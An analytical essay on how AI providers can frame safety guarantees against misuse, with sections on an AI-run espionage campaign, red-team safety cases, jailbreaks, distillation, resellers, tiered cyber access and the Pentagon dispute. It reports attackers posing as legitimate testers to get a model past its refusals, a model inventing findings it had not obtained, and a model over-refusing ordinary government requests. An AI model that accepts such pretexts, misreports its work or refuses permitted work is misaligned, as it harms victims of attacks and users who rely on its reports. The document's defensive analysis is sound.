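According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses and sorting stolen data, and at its peak performed several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the riskier steps. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

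The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Honest security testers do much of the same work with the same tools, but their targets have agreed to the test. A model can't confirm that agreement from what a user types.

The campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and the authorities. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. The espionage group used 30 hacking techniques, which is more than the median of 16 but comparable to dozens of accounts with only medium risk scores, so counting techniques would not have singled it out. The main difference was its scaffold, which let the model link the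 stages of an attack and carry out most of them alone.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that outside experts thought Anthropic had probably inflated Claude's role and played down the human one, and that some suspected a marketing tactic. The percentage is hard to interpret because it is Anthropic's own estimate and measures a share of the effort. Some decisions, such as choosing a government agency as a target, take little effort but matter a great deal. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that turned out not to work, so the operators had to check its results. The exact share matters little for a safety argument, because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work and that training failed regardless of the share.

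### Failure rates under attack

Suppose a provider samples its ordinary traffic and finds that the model gives dangerous help on 1 request in 1,000. This average would be the same if one unusual kind of request made up a thousandth of the traffic and always got dangerous help, while every other request got a safe response. Ordinary users would rarely make such a request, but an attacker who knew about it would succeed every time. A provider that relies on a failure rate measured on typical users is therefore assuming that nobody chooses inputs to cause a failure.

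An attacker with no such knowledge can simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 3,000 attempts, the chance is 95%. A provider needs about the same number of failure-free tests to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. So if a model only just meets that standard, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the provider needed tests will probably succeed.

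Real attempts are not independent. Someone who keeps sending the same request may fail every time for the same reason, and will then do worse than the formula predicts. Competent attackers do better than it predicts, because they learn from each failure and reuse whatever works. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's hidden reasoning. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the lab then launched a larger campaign with the techniques that had succeeded. The first successes therefore raised the chance of success for every later attempt, whereas in the formula that chance stays at 1 in 1,000.

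Banning accounts reduces the number of attempts, n, but doesn't change p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. If the provider bans an attacker after 10 attempts, each account has about a 1% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 100 accounts on average. If each account costs $50, including the value of the attacker's effort (an invented figure), the first success costs about $5,000 on average. Bans do much less against an attacker who already has a reliable technique and needs only one attempt.

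The price of a new account matters as much as the speed of a ban. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### Two ways to write the contract

A provider could assume in its contract that no user is trying to cause harm, and then guarantee the failure rate it measured on ordinary traffic, but nobody can check this assumption. Biological research, for instance, can often serve both medicine and weapons, and Anthropic says it can't reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical areas.

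The contract would also guarantee nothing during an attack like the espionage campaign. The government agencies the group targeted were not parties to any such contract and would have had no say in its assumptions.

The other way is to count attackers as part of the environment and promise less. The provider might assume that some users are attackers with at most a stated amount of skill and money, and guarantee that getting dangerous help will take them at least 60 days of extra work. Manufacturers rate safes similarly, by how many minutes they resist a burglar with certain tools. This contract does not refine the first one, because it assumes less but also guarantees less. However, it still applies when users lie about their intentions.

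Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. The first is an inability argument, like DeepMind's argument about scheming, and needs no promise of a delay. The second is for models that have the dangerous ability, and it depends on measures to prevent misuse.

### A safety case that measures delay

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works out an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. Experts first write a set of requests that represent a particular route to large-scale harm. The developer then pays a red team, people who play the attackers, to try to get the model to answer them. For each red-team member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

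The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the main test and make its results erratic. In the main test, red team members learn when they would have lost their account, and the developer adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and the developer uses that time to set the penalty.

These times feed into an estimate of risk. Suppose an attacker can make Q useful requests a day to a model without safeguards, so that r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes another E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same point after r/Q + E(r) days. With p(t) as the chance of success after t days, the model with safeguards satisfies

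p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

The safeguards don't lower the attacker's chance of eventual success, but they delay it, and some attackers will give up first.

In an invented example, 20 people each year attempt an attack that requires 60 answers from the model. At two requests a day, this takes 30 days without safeguards. The safeguards add one day per request, for a total of 90 days. Without an AI assistant, the work takes 180 days. One in ten of those who put in the necessary time succeeds.

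| Situation | Time needed | People willing to spend it | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 days | 1 | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 days | 10 | 1.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 days | 2 | 0.2 |

The assistant's added risk, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is 0.9 successes a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them. The developer may deploy the assistant only if the estimated risk stays below a threshold set in advance.

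If someone later discovers a technique that defeats the safeguards on every request, E(r) falls almost to zero and the expected number of successes in the example rises back towards 1.0. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working throughout deployment, and the developer commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards had collapsed, so responding within a month was fast enough.

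Most of this argument's assumptions concern the developer's own work. It assumes that the red team is at least as competent as the attackers, that the test safeguards are no stronger than the real ones, and that the developer will keep its promise to respond. An assessor could examine all of these, which is much better than having to assume that users are honest. Clymer and colleagues admit that some assumptions in their risk model are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious figures. The estimates still depend heavily on expert judgement, for example about how many people would spend 90 days on an attack.

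The argument would not have covered the 2025 espionage campaign, because it concerns novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A state-sponsored group has more experience and money, so a developer would need a red team of similar skill and much higher estimates of the time attackers will spend. The one-month response also depends on attackers needing weeks or months. According to Anthropic, Claude could find and exploit a weakness within hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

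### How current safeguards have held up

The behavior of real attackers provides some evidence about newer safeguards. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now block individual requests for prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware. All but one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an attempt by the Chinese developer Zhipu to copy the hacking skills of Fable, which belongs to the more heavily protected Fable and Mythos class. Zhipu gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company.

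This is encouraging, but Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it was available for less than three of the nine months covered. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects. Zhipu's switch shows that a provider can protect one model and still fail to stop an attacker, because attackers go to whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest protection. In a safety case for Fable alone, Zhipu's switch would count as a success, but a safety case for everything Anthropic sells would have to include what Zhipu then obtained from Opus.

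Filters also cover only the subjects they were designed for. Anthropic found researchers using Claude to redesign toxins, largely unhindered by its biological filter. The filter is meant to keep novices from getting known weapons of catastrophic potential, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. A guarantee about safeguards therefore has to state which attackers and which harms it covers.

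Attackers seem to be using AI for riskier work. Among the 832 banned accounts, the share with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample is also selective, since Anthropic included only accounts whose activities it knew in enough detail.

### Resold and stolen access

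In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine automated hacking software with either "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attacks exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

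A provider can't ban people from a model they have downloaded, so open models remove the limit on attempts. An analyst quoted in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) said that attackers who use older open models can start again after a refusal. Open models also complicate any guarantee about uplift. Suppose a free model raised the first row of the table from 0.1 to 0.6 successes a year. The hosted assistant with its safeguards would then add nothing to the risk, so its provider would easily meet its guarantee, even though successful attacks would be three times the 0.2 in the table.

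Resellers undermine the assumption that the provider's customer is the person using the model. Anthropic investigated one account and found that it was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Any condition the account holder had accepted, such as a ban on use in certain countries, had no effect on the people typing. Reselling also makes monitoring harder. The espionage campaign came to light through sustained activity, but a relay account's history mixes many people's work, and one person's work may be spread over several accounts.

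Sometimes the user doesn't know which model is answering. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. They could not have complied with Anthropic's conditions because they didn't know the conditions applied to them.

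Attackers also steal API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software to a provider. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a hacking tool sold on criminal forums runs on stolen keys. Anthropic describes a case in which criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting customers before giving them access would not have prevented this, since the key's rightful owner might have passed any check.

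When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale, they can require the user to prove their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that don't. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. These checks are harder to apply to an honest integrator, whose account looks much like a relay's because it also carries messages from many people the provider has never met.

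The provider therefore depends on the integrator to know its own users. It could make this a checkable condition by requiring the integrator to give each user a separate identifier, suspend those who repeatedly attempt misuse and watch for unexplained use of its key. The hospital integrator can meet most of this with staff logins, although logins don't protect against hostile text in the documents the assistant reads. A firm that offers a chatbot to the public has more to do. It also has a stronger incentive, because one user's conduct can lead Anthropic to suspend the firm's access.

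## One model released under two sets of conditions

A provider that runs its model on its own servers can enforce some of its conditions itself instead of relying on integrators to meet them. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names and enforced different conditions for each. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model at the same price, but it has looser safeguards and organisations have to apply for it.

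### From 40 organisations to the general public

The arrangement began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations were getting access. They belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, and Techzine reports that another 150 joined later.

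A public version followed within three months (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The new model was no less capable, but Anthropic had added classifiers to flag possible misuse. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic told users whenever this happened. The table draws on the launch announcements, including Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

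| Date (2026) | For everyone | For approved users |
|---|---|---|
| April | Nothing | Mythos Preview |
| June | Fable 5, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners |
| September | Fable 5.1, which may look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them | Mythos 5.1, at first only for some US organisations |
| November | Fable 5.2, with flagged cybersecurity requests going to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5 | Mythos 5.2, by application |

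### Moving a condition inside the component

A contract for the bare model would have to assume that no user wants help with an attack, which can't be checked. Fable includes the classifiers in the component, much as the improved dose calculator includes its own range check. Its contract can therefore allow any user and guarantee that the strongest model won't answer flagged requests. The contract for Mythos still assumes that users are professionals with permission for what they do, but Anthropic takes over much of the checking.

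Neither contract refines the other. Fable assumes less about its users, but a penetration tester, who attacks a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses, can't do the whole job with it. Fable's safeguards can also affect ordinary work. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps in the newer pair to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervene.

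### Vetting customers and identifying users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
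| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Vetting secures the assumption that the customer is a real organisation or person with a legitimate reason to do this work. Anthropic's software checks some of the conditions. For example, a workspace stays inactive until its key settings meet the tier's rules, and if a Red Team customer exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access. The customer only has to attest that it meets other conditions, such as background checks on staff.

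Vetting can't establish whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a particular test. In-house red teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test, but Anthropic can't check this, and the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign lied about having such approval. Honest applicants have to collect certificates and test reports, and Red Team reviews currently take longer than the two-week target.

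Approval covers only the customer's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it sells. It can get permission if its staff operate the model and review everything the client receives, or if its defensive product keeps clients from directing the model or reading its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which clients can prompt the model. An integrator can therefore build on Mythos only if its product prevents unvetted people from prompting the model.

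Knowing the organisation doesn't reveal who is typing. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check in which a user shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A verified identity lets Anthropic apply limits and bans to a person, but it doesn't reveal that person's intentions or prevent a colleague from borrowing the login. The check covers only Anthropic's own customers, so an integrator still has to identify its own users.

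Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could meet the condition only by blocking everyone. Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July.

### How OpenAI vets defenders

OpenAI started earlier and admitted more people. Its programme began in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it had several tiers, and stricter verification gave users access to more capable models. Since August, the programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers. OpenAI says Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security.

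The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates its cybersecurity capabilities as Critical, up from High for the previous cyber model.

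Daybreak Blue resembles Anthropic's approach, in which the safeguards vary and the model stays the same. Daybreak Red uses GPT-6 Cyber, a specially trained version of GPT-6 Astra, so test results for Astra may not hold for it. Anthropic, by contrast, could measure misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and expect about the same from Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. If that training works, it has the advantage of protecting against a model that exceeds a legitimate user's permission, which vetting the user can't do.

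### Filtering and rerouting requests

Filters enforce the assumption that dangerous requests don't reach the strongest model. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

A classifier can check the request and the reply, but not what the user will do with them. Defenders and attackers both look for vulnerabilities, so Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Even so, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. The government imposed its June restrictions after learning of their report. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases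 but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

In most Claude applications, a flagged request goes to the weaker model automatically, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* tells customers who use the API to configure this themselves. An integrator that does so is using two models with two error rates. If a fraction f of requests goes to the weaker one, the overall rate is

(1 − f)e₁ + f e₂

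where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the stronger and weaker models on the requests each receives. Suppose the hospital assistant misreads 1 weight in 1,000 on Fable and 4 in 1,000 on Opus (invented figures). If 5% of notes trigger the filter, the overall rate is 1.15 in 1,000. If half of them do, because notes about drugs and infections resemble biology research, it is 2.5. The integrator has to measure f on its own notes.

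### Restricting settings and keys

A provider can also remove an API option that attackers use. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the model's reasoning from those parts. Distillers had used this option to extract that reasoning and train competing models on it. Once the option is removed, the provider can safely assume that nobody copies the reasoning this way, but it still can't tell whether someone has found another way. Existing accounts kept the option at first, which gave honest developers time to adapt but also let distillers with existing accounts keep using it. Anthropic expected that extending the change to everyone would affect a small number of customers' custom integrations.

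Rules about keys work similarly. Defense Access currently allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it won't allow any. The criminals in Anthropic's September report used a stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day key would have stopped them sooner unless they could also steal its replacement. An expiry date doesn't show who is using the key. It also requires honest developers to build software that renews their credentials.

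### Pinning the model version

With version pinning, an integrator names an exact release in its requests and stays on that release until it decides to switch. This satisfies the assumption that the model in use is the one the integrator tested. Each Fable release has its own identifier, such as claude-fable-5-2, so the hospital integrator can finish testing a new release before switching to it.

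The identifier doesn't determine which safeguards apply, though. When Fable 5 came back in July, it had the same name but a different classifier, so an integrator's product could have started behaving differently without any change to its code. The identifier doesn't determine which model answers either, because flagged requests go to another model. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact identifier, the time and every fallback to another model. A provider could help by numbering the versions of its safeguards too, but it couldn't let customers keep an old version indefinitely, because it may have replaced that version to stop a known attack.

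Pinning a version also can't show whether the integrator has run any tests. It requires careful integrators to repeat their work with each new version, and Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months.

### Monitoring and suspension

Some attacks consist of many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days by default so it can look for patterns across requests. This supports the assumption that somebody will notice misuse the filters have missed. The retained traffic can't show what users do with the model's output on their own computers, or what they ask another company's model.

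Anthropic limits access where it can't monitor use. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so for now Anthropic's security programme is available there only to organisations with an exemption from data retention.

Suspension is the remedy when monitoring finds a problem, but honest customers can also lose access, as they did for almost three weeks in June. An integrator may therefore need a plan that covers weeks without the model.

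### Withholding the weights

All these measures depend on requests passing through servers where the provider's rules apply. Anthropic sells Fable and Mythos through its own platform and large cloud companies, and doesn't offer the weights for download. This secures the assumption that nobody runs the model without its safeguards, but it also means that honest customers, such as hospitals, can't run the model on their own computers or keep using it during a suspension. Controlling access doesn't let Anthropic measure how much of the model's ability someone has already copied by distillation, so Fable's classifiers also look for distillation.

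A provider can enforce little without this control. Kimi K2.7, for example, belongs to a series of models whose weights Moonshot publishes. When Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic could respond by changing the classifier on its own servers. Moonshot can put a filter on its hosted service, but it can't install one on a copy somebody has already downloaded.

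That person needs no account, so Moonshot has nobody to vet or ban. They choose the settings and can leave out any filter that comes with the model. The version stays the same for as long as they keep the file, even if Moonshot later finds a serious fault and publishes a safer one. A licence can forbid certain uses, but a breach on a private computer will usually be a silent violation. The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse, which further training can weaken. An honest integrator can still vet its users and run its own filters and monitoring on a downloaded model, but it has to do the work that Anthropic does for Fable's customers.

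Open models also affect what a hosted filter achieves. Anthropic has proposed four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak scores low on the first if widely available models can already do the same thing. As open models improve, they will be able to do more of what the filters block, and the inconvenience to honest users will be harder to justify.

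### Objections and replies

The complaint about false refusals is well founded. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models. Anthropic replies that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal, and that its filters have become more precise. It expected Fable 5.1 to bring about 60% fewer interventions per session in its programming tool, Claude Code. Its newer biology filter flags harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often. Part of the improvement in cybersecurity came from Anthropic trying to block less, because it allowed Fable to look for vulnerabilities. Approved security teams may still find some permitted work blocked.

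Both the identity checks and the stored conversations raise privacy concerns. TechRadar reported that some users feared the company would use their documents for other purposes. Anthropic says that an outside firm, Persona, holds the images and that nobody trains models on them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic also says it uses business conversations only for safety, logs every time a person looks at them and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic is also introducing a system in which the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage and the customer does any human review by default. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no retention. This gives them more privacy, but Anthropic has for now given up this form of monitoring for them, which weakens any guarantee that relies on it.

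Customers also depend on the provider's judgement. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a security team's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An integrator between the two may be unable to help. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, a help page for a programming tool, explains that the blocks come from Anthropic's API and that Cursor doesn't set any of the programme's terms. Anthropic lets users appeal account bans and has US government researchers test its safeguards. It also wants the industry to share a standard for jailbreaks. After the June suspension, which it considered unjustified, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

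The last objection is that a few companies now decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. Established firms can produce the required evidence more easily, and Mythos 5.1 initially went only to American organisations. Anthropic has since opened its lowest tier to individuals, and a small testing firm can qualify for the middle one with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and one recent piece of evidence of its work. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Part of OpenAI's answer is *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. This should help a water utility that qualifies but can't afford the tools, though not one that the provider rejects.

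## Military use of Claude and the cost of narrow conditions

Anthropic can itself enforce many of its conditions on Fable, but it had no such control over the Claude models that the US Department of Defense used for national security work. It relied instead on two written exclusions, which the department demanded that it remove.

### The two excluded uses

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026, the usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive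 cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include such a clause, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

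Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, and the formal label followed on 3 March. The next day, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and told him they were "very close".

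The Pentagon and Anthropic stated nearly the same intentions. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic said in March that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. They disagreed about whether a supplier could put those limits in a contract.

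Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). If the department followed Hegseth's order, its contracts with all three permit any lawful use. OpenAI's agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to staff. He apologised for the memo after it leaked.

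### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August, the California court ruled that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once it is installed on the department's systems.

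In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority noted restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation.

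On the technical question, both courts can be right. Anthropic can't alter a model once it is installed, but its training has already shaped what the model will refuse. The California court gives an example from 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests it introduced the limits maliciously.

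On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

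The department hasn't waited for a court decision. In September, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre, confirmed in early October that the department had stopped using them. A victory in court would clear Anthropic's name but wouldn't oblige the department to buy Claude again.

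### What Anthropic could not see

The California court calls the two exclusions a purely contractual limit. While the department was still a customer, Anthropic had no way to find out whether it respected them. Anthropic can't read the department's prompts or see the risk scores that software in Claude Gov gives them, and the software can't block anything.

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, when the department still had months to phase Claude out. Prensa Libre reports that the department had used Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the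 strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

It isn't publicly known whether Claude had any part in that strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reported that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. His answer is unsurprising given what Anthropic can observe. A provider can't check a condition on a use it can't see, so it would not detect a breach.

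Access to the prompts might not have been enough either. Suppose reviewers spend half an hour on each of 1,000 proposed targets. That takes 500 hours, so finishing in a day would require about 21 people on duty around the clock. A single person who approved a target every 86 seconds would also get through the list in a day. A human makes the final decision in both cases, but the decision means very little in the second. The text that Claude receives may be identical in both. To check a condition about autonomous warfare, somebody has to know how many reviewers there are and how they work.

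The department knows this, so in principle it can check the condition, but it is also the party the condition is meant to restrain, and no one else can check it. Anthropic's attempts to learn more or to have a say counted against it. In his memo justifying the label, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to one of the department's software vendors. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question.

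Michael also objected that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to an exclusion. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But an officer would understandably regard a phone call to a supplier during a battle as a veto. Asking how the model is being used is different, because a supplier needs some of that information to keep its account of safe use up to date. An auditor with security clearance could answer such questions afterwards from the department's records, without giving Anthropic any power over an operation.

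### Who should set the limits

The department's best argument is that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses its product, just as a truck manufacturer doesn't tell the army where it may drive. This argument works even if the department never wants Claude for either excluded use. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts limit what those forces may do, but Anthropic isn't accountable to those voters. Its terms may also be unclear at a critical moment. The appeals court noted that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas.

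Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its product is unreliable. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits reflected the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he argues that fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day. He says Anthropic offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, and that the department did not accept. On this view, the exclusion resembles the temperature limit on a chip, and Anthropic could lift it once tests showed the model was good enough. The department tests each model before approving it, so it has its own evidence, but presumably much less than the company that trained the model.

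This argument is convincing for weapons but less so for surveillance. Anthropic said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is a point about reliability. But its broader concern was that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), also argued in court that existing law does too little to protect people from it. They may well be right, but this danger comes from Claude working as intended. An AI company has no special authority on what the law should allow, though it is still free to decide what it sells.

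An assumption limits a guarantee but doesn't forbid uses outside it. Anthropic could therefore have let the department use Claude in autonomous weapons while stating that it guaranteed nothing about the results, and the department would have accepted the risk. That arrangement would be reasonable if the buyer bore the harm from failures. In war, most of the people harmed when a weapon hits the wrong target are not parties to the contract, which is a good reason for a supplier to refuse the use altogether.

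### What each condition costs

Anthropic's exclusions removed two uses and left the department free to find thousands of others. Much of the value of a general-purpose model lies in uses that nobody listed in advance, but a guarantee is strongest when the provider knows exactly what the model will be used for. Suppose a provider permits a set of uses A. If e(u) is the error rate in use u and r(u) is the revenue from it, the best error rate the provider can promise across all permitted uses, and its total revenue, are

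promise = the largest e(u) in A

revenue = the sum of r(u) over A

Removing a use from A never weakens the promise, but it costs any revenue from that use. The figures in the table are invented, and each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition added | Best promise: errors no more than | Yearly revenue from permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | No figure | $1,000 million |
| The model only copies numbers out of documents | 1 in 50 | $200 million |
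| The documents are typed | 1 in 500 | $120 million |
| They are hospital notes in English | 1 in 2,000 | $15 million |
| The notes give all weights in kilograms | 1 in 5,000 | $10 million |

With the last condition, the promise is useful to the hospital integrator, but the provider gives up 99% of its revenue. A condition that excludes a use already safer than the riskiest one is a worse deal than these, because it reduces revenue without changing the promise.

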